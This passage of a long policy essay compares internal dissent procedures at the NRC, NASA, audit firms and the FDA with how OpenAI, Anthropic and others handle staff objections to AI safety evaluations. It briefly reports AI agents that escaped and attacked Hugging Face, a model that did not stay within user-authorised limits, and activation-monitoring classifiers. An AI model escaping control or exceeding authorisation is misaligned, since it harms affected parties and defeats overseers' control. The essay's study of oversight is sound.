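| Screening | The programme's manager, with the director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at informal settlement | The programme's manager, the submitter and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Appointing a panel | The same officials, in consultation with the submitter | 10 |
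| Review and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | The head of the office or region responsible, or a deputy | 30 |

The targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months. A panel normally has three members, one of them from the submitter's list. The chair must not be the submitter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's superior, and should if possible come from outside her chain of command. If possible, members should not have helped to form the disputed position. The panel may not consider the submitter's qualifications or motives, which is a sensible rule because a junior or resentful employee can still be right about a technical problem.

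The panel only makes a recommendation. The head of the office that produced the document usually decides, and that person manages the people the submitter disagrees with. If she loses, she has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office is one of the few that report to them. The agency aims to decide appeals within 77 business days, and that decision is final. Contractors can't appeal. An employee who used every stage could wait more than ten months for a final answer, even if everyone met the targets.

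The programme does not suspend the disputed position while a submission is under review. Senior officials are supposed to act at once if a submission appears to raise an immediate danger, and the director of the Office of Enforcement must approve any extension of the 135 days. This arrangement is reasonable for a rule that has been in force for years, but it would do little for an evaluator whose company plans to release a model within days. The procedure for objecting to a draft is a more useful example for her.

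One case documented in NRC (2010) gives an idea of how long the process can take. An employee disputed how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. He filed on 6 October 2008, and the agency accepted the case the same day. The memo sending his appeal to the executive director is dated 15 July 2009, more than nine months later. The agency released the case papers in June 2010.

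The choice of panel members matters too. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The NRC had allowed the plant to keep running for up to 62 days with one emergency diesel generator out of action. One member of the panel came from the dissenter's list and management chose three others, and a majority sided with management. On the group's account, management's choice of members made that outcome likely. Although the dissenter lost, the panel made 18 observations about the agency's handling of the approval, including that the owner had split its request in two, a practice the agency's guidance did not cover.

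### How much NRC staff use and trust these procedures

Staff rarely use either route. The NRC's charts of non-concurrences filed from 2007 to 2019 have an axis that ends at 25 a year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed about 2,800 employees, so even 25 objections a year would be fewer than one per hundred employees.

A small number of cases could mean that people settle most disagreements by talking, or that they are afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both procedures, noted that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure how well the procedures work. For a time the count was also unreliable. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that the agency identify every Form 757 submitted so far and store them all in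 one place.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of Enforcement surveyed employees who had formally dissented, and Government Executive reported the results in *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Three quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, a quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32 per cent said that anyone had fully considered their views before making the decision.

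Those answers can't show that dissent caused the poor reviews, because some respondents might have received them anyway and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. The report also warned that the belief in retaliation can itself keep people quiet, even if some complaints are unfounded.

Wider surveys found the same fear among staff who had never filed. In 2016 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that employees worried about negative consequences from using either procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reported that only 15 per cent of staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern as a Differing Professional Opinion, and 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The group's *Chillin'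 at the NRC* reported that nearly a fifth expected bad repercussions for those who used the opinion programme, while 61 per cent felt that staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The rest probably include people who had no firm opinion.

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals just before she retired in January 2018. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, concluded from it that people at the agency expected to suffer for raising concerns. The agency had circulated the study internally, and NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) shows that Lochbaum requested a copy. Congress later required NRC to report on the progress of its follow-up, and NRC submitted the report in 2019.

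Retaliation was already against the rules. Under the current directive, a manager who punishes an employee for filing risks discipline, and a filing may not count against the employee in her performance appraisals. She can also complain of retaliation to the inspector general, her union or the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that protects whistleblowers. The surveys suggest that such rules don't reassure people much by themselves.

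Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and more than 200 suggestions from senior managers, dissenters, panel members and outsiders. He noted that a well-founded objection improves a decision only if someone raises it and the process then reaches the right answer. If the experience is unpleasant, the agency therefore loses future objections as well as the present one. Interviewees broadly agreed that the agency should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal reply. They also wanted the effort spent on a case to match its importance. The agency's tracking data confirmed complaints that the procedures were slow.

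Harrison recommended, among other things, more openness about outcomes and an ombudsman to help people settle disputes informally. The 2020 and 2023 directives added a stage called rapid resolution, in which the programme's manager brings the two sides together before the formal review begins. If they agree, this saves months, but the submitter then withdraws her case, and the NRC keeps the file of a withdrawn professional opinion for internal use only.

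The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop on the NRC's culture in June 2025 with former commissioners, managers and staff. One of its four sessions was about improving both of the agency's dissent procedures. Pressure for speed has grown. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a presidential order that caps decisions on new reactors at 18 months and licence renewals at 12. A non-concurrence normally has to be answered before a manager signs, so when the deadline is fixed, everyone involved has a reason not to want one filed.

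The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also lost many of the experts its dissent panels need. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation, found that more than 400 people had left the agency since President Trump took office, with heavy losses among reactor safety staff and people with ten or more years of service. In June 2025, Trump also dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. Appealing to an agency's leaders protects a dissenter less when those leaders can lose their own jobs for disagreeing.

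### NASA's three choices

Under NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The second option is useful because most disagreements don't warrant a formal process. A dissent concerns a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interest and important enough for higher management to review.

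At NASA, any team member may raise a formal dissent. When time permits, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions, the reasons for and likely effects of each, and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, the two sides can present the same material orally and write it up afterwards. Management must record its decision, give it to the dissenter and put it in the project's files. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The rules call for prompt decisions but don't specify a number of days.

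Writing the dissent jointly is unusual, but it can leave the committee with less to resolve than a form completed by one person. The biology evaluator and the colleague who wrote the marking guide could probably agree that the guide omits the 20 repairs, that nobody has checked them and that 15 correct ones would reach the threshold. The committee would then only have to consider the remaining disagreements. However, a junior employee may find it harder to draft a paper with the manager she is challenging.

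The other part of NASA's system is the technical authority. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, 17 years after managers overruled engineers' objections to launching Challenger, investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA now has three lines of technical authority, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. They report to the administrator separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and don't depend on a project's budget. A manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the technical authority to agree that the risk is technically acceptable. If the two disagree, each takes the question up their own reporting line. The manager may continue the work at his own risk in the meantime, but must tell the next level up.

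In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank's foam insulation, which could break off and strike the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. The two men recorded their objection on the flight readiness certificate and did not take it further, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. That outcome doesn't show that Griffin was right about the risk, because even a launch with a one in a hundred chance of disaster would usually end well.

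Consultants who compared dissent procedures for the NRC found that NASA also had an ombudsman and let people submit differing views anonymously. According to Harrison's summary of their work, NASA measured its system only through staff survey questions about safety culture. A good written procedure doesn't show how freely people use it.

### Disagreements inside an audit

Each of the four audit opinions states the auditor's conclusion about a company's accounts, but not whether the audit team agreed. The rules on disagreement within the team are stricter than those at either agency in one respect, because they can delay the report.

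Under ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, the audit firm must have a procedure for resolving differences of opinion within the audit team, or between the team and a specialist it consulted or the reviewer who checks its work. The team must follow that procedure. The partner in charge must see that the firm records the conclusion and acts on it, and may not date the report, which can't go out undated, until the difference is resolved. The procedure may resolve a difference with a decision that the dissenter still thinks is wrong.

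Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its documentation standard, AS 1215, requires the audit file to describe disagreements about the final conclusions on significant matters and the basis on which the firm resolved them. A team member who still disagrees with the final conclusion should document that disagreement herself. The firm must keep the file for seven years, and PCAOB inspectors can read it.

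Another PCAOB standard, AS 1220, requires an engagement quality review, in which a partner who did not take part in the audit, or someone of equivalent standing, examines the team's significant judgements. The firm can't let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it, and the reviewer may not approve it if he knows of a significant deficiency in the work. Junior members of the team therefore have a possible ally who can stop the report, but the reviewer usually belongs to the same firm and shares its interest in keeping the client.

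Auditors who check management systems against ISO standards, such as those on quality or information security, follow separate rules for disagreements with the organisation they audit. ISO 19011, a general guide, advises auditors to discuss diverging opinions at the closing meeting, resolve them if possible and record any that remain. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which binds the bodies that issue certificates, requires these steps and also requires auditors to refer unresolved opinions to the certification body. People who did not carry out the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

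ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, so that standard's duty to record and refer unresolved differences of opinion also applies to these audits. This duty helps a client who disputes a finding, because it brings the dispute before someone outside the audit team. It does much less for a team member who disagrees with her team leader, and her only remedy may be the certification body's internal procedures.

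### Eteplirsen, where the dissenters lost in public

In 2016 senior scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used its dispute procedure over the drug eteplirsen. Sarepta Therapeutics had developed it for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles waste because the body makes almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects them. Sarepta's main clinical study had only 12 boys and no placebo group after the first 24 weeks. Sarepta also relied on muscle samples from a second trial, in which average dystrophin rose over 48 weeks from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the level in healthy people.

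US law allows accelerated approval of a drug for a serious disease when it changes a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the evidence for eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, did not meet this standard. The agency's own reviewers also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in July.

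Ellis Unger, the office director who had led the opposition, appealed four days later. His case went to a board chaired by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, who was outside Woodcock's line of command, and then to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Borio agreed with the reviewers about the evidence. In September, Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug on the 19th. The appeal had delayed the approval by about two months.

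Woodcock argued that the law gives the agency flexibility for rare and fatal diseases, and that the boys had few other options. The drug appeared fairly safe, and even a small amount of dystrophin might slow the disease, since patients with a milder form of muscular dystrophy make some of the protein. She thought the drug had raised dystrophin and that this was reasonably likely to help. If the drug worked, refusing it would also have meant that boys permanently lost the ability to walk.

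Unger replied that an increase of about a third of one per cent of normal was far too small to be likely to matter. He called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo" and warned that families would accept the cost, the risk of infusions and false hope in return for nothing. He also feared that approval would lower the standard for later drugs. Neither disputed the measured rise in dystrophin, but they disagreed about what it implied and how much doubt the law allows.

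Later evidence has not settled the question, but it supports the reviewers more than it supports Woodcock. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had made its approval conditional on a further trial, due to finish by about 2021, but Sarepta did not start it until 2020. That trial compared higher doses with the approved one and had no placebo group. Studies that compared treated boys with records of untreated ones suggest that those on the drug stay able to walk for longer. However, the company supported much of this research, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their care. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal, which the company attributed partly to disruption from the pandemic. The FDA later approved three drugs similar to eteplirsen because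 they raised dystrophin, so Unger's worry about precedent looks justified.

The procedure did not necessarily fail, since people who did not report to Woodcock reviewed Unger's dissent and the head of the agency gave him a written decision. The FDA published both sides' memos when it approved the drug, so readers can judge the dispute for themselves. A 2007 law requires the agency to post its reviews of newly approved drugs, including disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. The law also bars managers from altering a reviewer's finished scientific review. If that rule applied to the biology test, the committee could overrule the evaluator's paragraph about the 20 answers, but nobody could delete it.

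According to Harrison's summary, the FDA's drug centre also had an ombudsman, and officials who decided against a recommendation had to write a memo explaining why. The centre's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. The summary does not give the size of the improvement, but the result is one of the few pieces of evidence that publicity makes people think better of a dissent procedure.

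### Three tests

Managers can follow every step of a dissent procedure and still ignore the dissenter. To judge whether a procedure prevents this, it helps to ask whether someone must answer her in writing, whether she can reach someone outside her chain of command, and whether the record becomes public.

| Procedure | Written answer owed | Someone outside the line of command | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
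| NRC, objection to a draft | Only if she asks for one | Little: the Office of Enforcement screens the case, but a manager above the signer answers it | If managers agree, or through a records request |
| NRC, professional opinion | Yes | Partly: an outside panel advises, but the office head decides | If managers agree, or through a records request |
| NASA | Yes | Yes, through the technical authorities | Not as a rule; it goes into project files |
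| Audit | The file must record how the firm resolved the matter, but no rule owes her a personal reply | Partly: the reviewer is outside the team but usually inside the firm | No |
| FDA | Yes | Yes, a board under the chief scientist, then the commissioner | Yes, for newly approved drugs |

The FDA does best on all three tests, but its dissenters in the eteplirsen case still lost. The NRC's programme for professional opinions does fairly well on paper, yet many NRC staff say they would be afraid to use it. The tests therefore measure whether a dissent can get a fair hearing, and a company would need other evidence to learn whether people dare to ask for one.

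They also don't address timing. An audit firm can't issue its report while a difference of opinion remains unresolved, the NRC normally holds a draft until the objection is answered, and the FDA delayed its decision on eteplirsen for the appeal. By contrast, NASA lets a manager proceed at risk before a dissent is resolved, and a settled NRC position stays in force while it is being challenged. An answer that arrives after the decision is much less useful when the harm would be hard to reverse, as with the release of a model whose weights anyone can download.

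A written answer takes less work to adopt than independent review or publication. In the biology case, the committee might need an hour to explain why it did or did not order a second marking. Independent review takes more work, and at a small company everyone with the expertise may have worked on the model. Publication is risky because a full account of the 20 answers could teach readers how to repair a dangerous laboratory procedure. The nuclear regulator has the same problem with security information, and it can release a dissent with the sensitive passages blacked out.

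## Who can object and who can overrule inside AI companies

AI developers don't have to adopt the nuclear regulator's dissent forms or NASA's appeals process. Each company writes its own rules for handling a note like the biology evaluator's about the 20 rejected answers, and it can change them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their rules, so outsiders can trace who at each company would have to read her note and who could set it aside.

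### A doubted score at OpenAI

Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reads the evaluator's score and note in the Capabilities Report and may clear the model without looking further. An evaluator who wants a second score may get one if the group orders a deep dive or asks an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence, but she can't require either, and the group doesn't have to reply to her.

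Her best argument comes from OpenAI's own policy. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. It also aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". A marking guide that rejects workable repairs lowers recall, the share of dangerous models that a test catches. A group that used the 65 per cent to clear the model would be treating a lower bound as an upper bound, despite a written warning that the true figure may be higher.

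The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints its members and chair. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. Members serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework contains no voting rule, so if five members shared the evaluator's doubt and the chair did not, the chair's view could become the group's recommendation.

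OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, the group's decision and its reasoning. The group must also send leadership a rationale with its recommendation. But the framework has no provision for written dissent, so leadership could receive a confident recommendation without learning that most members opposed it. The framework doesn't stop a member from telling the chief executive in person, but she would have to bypass the chair, and the chief executive decides whether to reappoint her.

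Leadership has the final say on releases and on accepting any remaining risk, unless the board intervenes. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. This is the only power in the framework to overrule the chief executive, and it works only if the directors learn that there is something to review. The framework has no procedure for an evaluator or a member of the advisory group to refer a dispute to them.

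Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The evaluator could therefore find out whether the group recommended release, but she might not learn whether anyone discussed her 20 answers.

### Deciding without the committee

Leadership can also act before the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation. According to the framework, "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot block a decision by prolonging the debate.

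There is a reasonable case for this clause. Without it, an advisory group could block a launch by never finishing its review, giving it an unintended veto. It also applies to decisions to hold a model back. Few people would want the chief executive to wait for a committee if a model began attacking other companies' computers on a Saturday night. The clause also leaves one person clearly responsible for the result.

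OpenAI has no equivalent of the rules that normally make nuclear managers and audit partners wait until someone has dealt with an objection, which disadvantages anyone whose doubt takes time to check. The evaluator's second marking might take two days, and leadership could release the model on the first day. The framework doesn't require leadership to record that it went ahead without the group's advice, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

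OpenAI could keep most of the benefit with a narrower clause. Leadership could delay or restrict a model on its own at any time, but it could release a model without the group's recommendation only after giving the group a fixed number of days to finish. The group could then not hold up a release indefinitely by stalling, and an evaluator with a specific doubt would know how long she had.

### The promised rewrite

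OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so the current rules may not last much longer. It plans to involve outside organisations. Constantin reported that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

When OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires classifiers that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. This takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. A colleague who thought the model was more dangerous would have been disputing an estimate, and OpenAI's procedures handle that kind of disagreement least well.

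There is no sign that OpenAI had published a new version of its April 2025 framework by late November 2026. It was still applying that framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that OpenAI was still using the old scale on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and its predecessor High.

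OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. It says the resulting determinations "may" be reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that some decisions could be made without the group seeing them. The document doesn't replace the April 2025 appendix that sets out who decides, so that appendix is still the best public guide to who can overrule whom.

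In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but a model reached Critical first. Under the existing text, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI apparently specified them in the announcement of 1 September, which had a section on the safeguards required. An employee who thought these safeguards too weak would have had trouble showing a breach, because the company decides what meets the standard.

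The safety-case proposal would help dissenters more than changing the committee's membership would. If a team had to justify each training run in writing before continuing it, an evaluator could challenge the justification months before anyone announced a launch date. She could also object to a particular step in the argument, which is easier than objecting to an overall judgement.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

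Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has changed often. In the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff charged with making the policy work, together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company could release it. Those versions also committed the company to keeping the officer's post. Requiring the officer's agreement helps a dissenter only if the officer is willing to refuse, but it gives her a second person to persuade, one whose main job is safety.

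Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, moved the reasoning into periodic risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports assess overall risk and marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause, and explain why the company decided to continue. Anthropic can therefore state in a risk report that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. Like an evaluator who signs with a stated reservation, the company would then be disclosing its doubt without changing the decision.

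A company that wants to launch a model can always point to a rival and argue that its own release adds little risk, which makes arguments from marginal risk tempting. When Anthropic bases a decision to go ahead partly on such an argument, its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was created to elect members of that board, must approve. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that it isn't meaningfully increasing the overall risk, but the provision doesn't require the board's approval. In this respect, an Anthropic evaluator who distrusts the reasoning has a better chance than one at OpenAI that someone above the chief executive will examine it.

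Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 29 April, also gave the Trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Version 3.4 has separate rules for selecting reviewers, for their access and timing, and for what a review should contain.

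Such rapid revision has mixed effects on dissent. An evaluator who thinks a threshold is wrong needs someone to change it, and Anthropic does change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. However, a threshold that changes every few months loses some of its value as a commitment made before anyone has seen the scores. Listing the changes in the report reduces this problem because readers can check whether a threshold moved just as a model approached it.

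The chapter on misaligned models in the same report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the risk assessment, but no section for disagreements among the staff. Anthropic does put some internal criticism in writing, since it gave METR a draft of its internal review of an earlier report. Publishing a short account of what employees disputed would take little more work.

Google DeepMind's rules are less specific. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework made corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council responsible for approving the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It described what these councils review, but not how staff could object to a result or appeal a council's decision.

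### Where a breach goes and where a disagreement goes

Companies have built their staff reporting channels mainly for rule-breaking. Anthropic lists three channels. An emergency system handles incidents such as harmful uses of its services, a general forum lets staff share concerns and suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel is specifically for reporting potential violations of the commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises confidentiality protections so that staff can report without fear of retaliation.

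Under the 2025 policy, reports of noncompliance went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but a report about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board instead. Because the officer also took part in decisions about models, an employee who believed he had approved a release in breach of the policy would otherwise have had to ask him to investigate himself. The exception did not cover an employee who thought the officer had followed the policy but reached the wrong answer.

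Anthropic's reporting policy also protects people who refuse work that they believe would breach the scaling policy. This right is especially valuable to an engineer whose manager tells her to skip a required test. It is less useful to the biology evaluator. She believes that signing the report would mislead people, but not that it would breach anything, so the protection might not cover her if she refused.

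OpenAI directs staff to its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024. As written, the policy is broader than Anthropic's anonymous channel because it also covers concerns about implementation, but OpenAI's promise to investigate is no broader.

The four kinds of doubt about the biology test would therefore go to different places.

| Doubt | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague used the locked questions to adjust the prompts | Raising Concerns Policy, with a promised investigation if this may breach the framework | Anonymous channel, if this may breach the scaling policy |
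| The marking guide rejects repairs that would work | A note in the Capabilities Report, or a concern about implementation | General forum |
| The 70 per cent line is too high | The same, or an appeal to the Safety Advisory Group, which approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds | General forum |
| The summary claims too much | A note in the Capabilities Report | General forum |

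Even the first row is uncertain, because a protocol for one test is usually much more detailed than the company's safety policy, and a person can break the protocol without clearly breaking the policy. An investigator might agree that the colleague contaminated the test and still find no breach of the policy, unless the policy requires evaluators to follow their protocols.

This arrangement also encourages people to describe disagreements as misconduct. The biology evaluator could claim that the marking guide violates OpenAI's commitment to high recall, which would entitle her to an investigation. Her claim would probably fail, because the company commits itself to investing in good tests, which is much easier to show than having them. Meanwhile, the colleague who wrote the guide would face a complaint, although the evaluator only wanted another biologist to look at 20 answers. A company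 could avoid this by promising a written reply to any substantiated technical objection, whether or not anybody broke a rule.

Breaches also have consequences outside the company that honest mistakes may not. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, the remedy is better monitoring, but if someone raised them and a manager dismissed the warning, the company failed to act on a dissent.

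No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

### What the European Code asks about challenge

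The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to covering cases where an evaluator disagrees with a result that followed the protocol. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. The code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture" and lists signs that a company has one.

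One of those signs is that staff can openly discuss and challenge decisions on severe risks, including decisions that followed every rule. Other signs are that the staff who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias, that people use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on what they report, and that anonymous surveys find employees comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey would reveal the problem that the US nuclear regulator had, where the procedures existed but many people were afraid to use them. The Code also expects companies to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who give information to the authorities.

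These are examples of good practice, so a signatory can choose other ways to show a healthy culture. The Code doesn't specify who must answer a challenge, how quickly, or whether the company must keep a record of it. An evaluator could cite the Code when asking for a reply, but couldn't use it to demand that the committee wait.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It has no passage on staff challenging decisions, and it refers readers who want details of who decides on a release to the same appendix that contains the filibuster clause. The fuller document behind the summary may contain more on these points. When it published the summary in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

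Two commitments in the summary could still help the biology evaluator. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. She could ask the company to include, as one of those conditions, a second marking that accepts 15 or more of the 20 repairs. For models that the EU's law covers, OpenAI also promises to reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. If the condition were written down before release, it would be harder to dispute later that the justification had been undermined.

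Only the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the Head of Preparedness and a few other executives may propose updates to the summary. An evaluator who thinks a risk tier is in the wrong place would have to persuade one of them to propose a change.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The existence of OpenAI's Preparedness team, the team most closely associated with the company's framework, came into dispute in August 2026. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattack. Dylan Scandinaro, Head of Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI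 systems that improve themselves.

On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web published the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have sought comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject, so much of the dispute is over whether a team split in this way still exists.

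If OpenAI did disband its Preparedness team, the same people could still overrule an evaluator. The company's 2025 framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board, but none to a Preparedness team by name. Disbanding the team might, however, change who writes the Capabilities Report and whom an evaluator goes to first with a doubt.

Reporting lines matter more than the team's name. OpenAI says its leaders for biology and cyberattack risks answer to a head of safety, which would give an evaluator's managers some distance from the launch. The Next Web reported that they sit inside the teams shipping the product, where the same manager might have to meet a release date and judge a borderline score. It also gave the argument for dispersing safety staff, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while those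 who work next to the engineers know the models better. Which effect is larger would depend on the managers and how the company rewards them, and neither account covers that.

The timing does not show that OpenAI wanted fewer warnings. In early August, after the reported break-up, the company slowed work on Astra because of its cyber abilities, so somebody could still warn leadership and get it to act. But one warning about the company's most prominent model is weak evidence about smaller disagreements, where a dissenter is more likely to need an ally with the authority to insist. The Next Web named no successor to Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness.

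### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A second event that autumn looked like a clear success for internal testing. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI mentioned in November that it had held the model back.

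The decision shows that OpenAI can stop a planned release of a leading model because of its own tests, despite strong commercial reasons to launch. It is evidence against the view that the company's internal testing is only for show.

The delay doesn't show that dissent worked. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the test results plainly supported a delay, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended one, or whether an employee had to argue for it against a manager. The framework's capability thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but not whether a model stays within authorised limits. That fits better under the safeguards against a misaligned model, where OpenAI gives examples of relevant evidence but sets no pass mark. So the decision was probably a judgement, and someone may well have disagreed with it in either direction. OpenAI was also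 under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, which gave it reasons to be careful that had little to do with its dissent procedures.

Publicly known cases are also a biased sample. When a company holds a model back, the delay is often visible and reporters ask about it, but when it releases a model over an evaluator's objection, outsiders see an ordinary launch. Even with a long list of shelved models, outsiders would therefore know little about how often leadership overrules objections, unless the company also published the ones it rejected.

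That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He called the delay a precaution that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted, and said it would give the company time to improve its security and its standards for alignment. The delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. A chief executive can make this kind of decision because of a general unease that he need not document. The biology evaluator would need his agreement, or the board's, to delay a release by two days, even though she has 20 answers that she can show to anyone.

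## What outside evaluators may see, say and publish

Suppose the biologist who found the 20 rejected answers works for an outside organisation, and the developer has invited her to check its biology test. The developer's safety committee can't edit her report, and its chief executive can't fire her. But her contract with the developer determines which files she may open, whom she may question and how much of what she learns she may publish.

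### How contract terms limit a doubt

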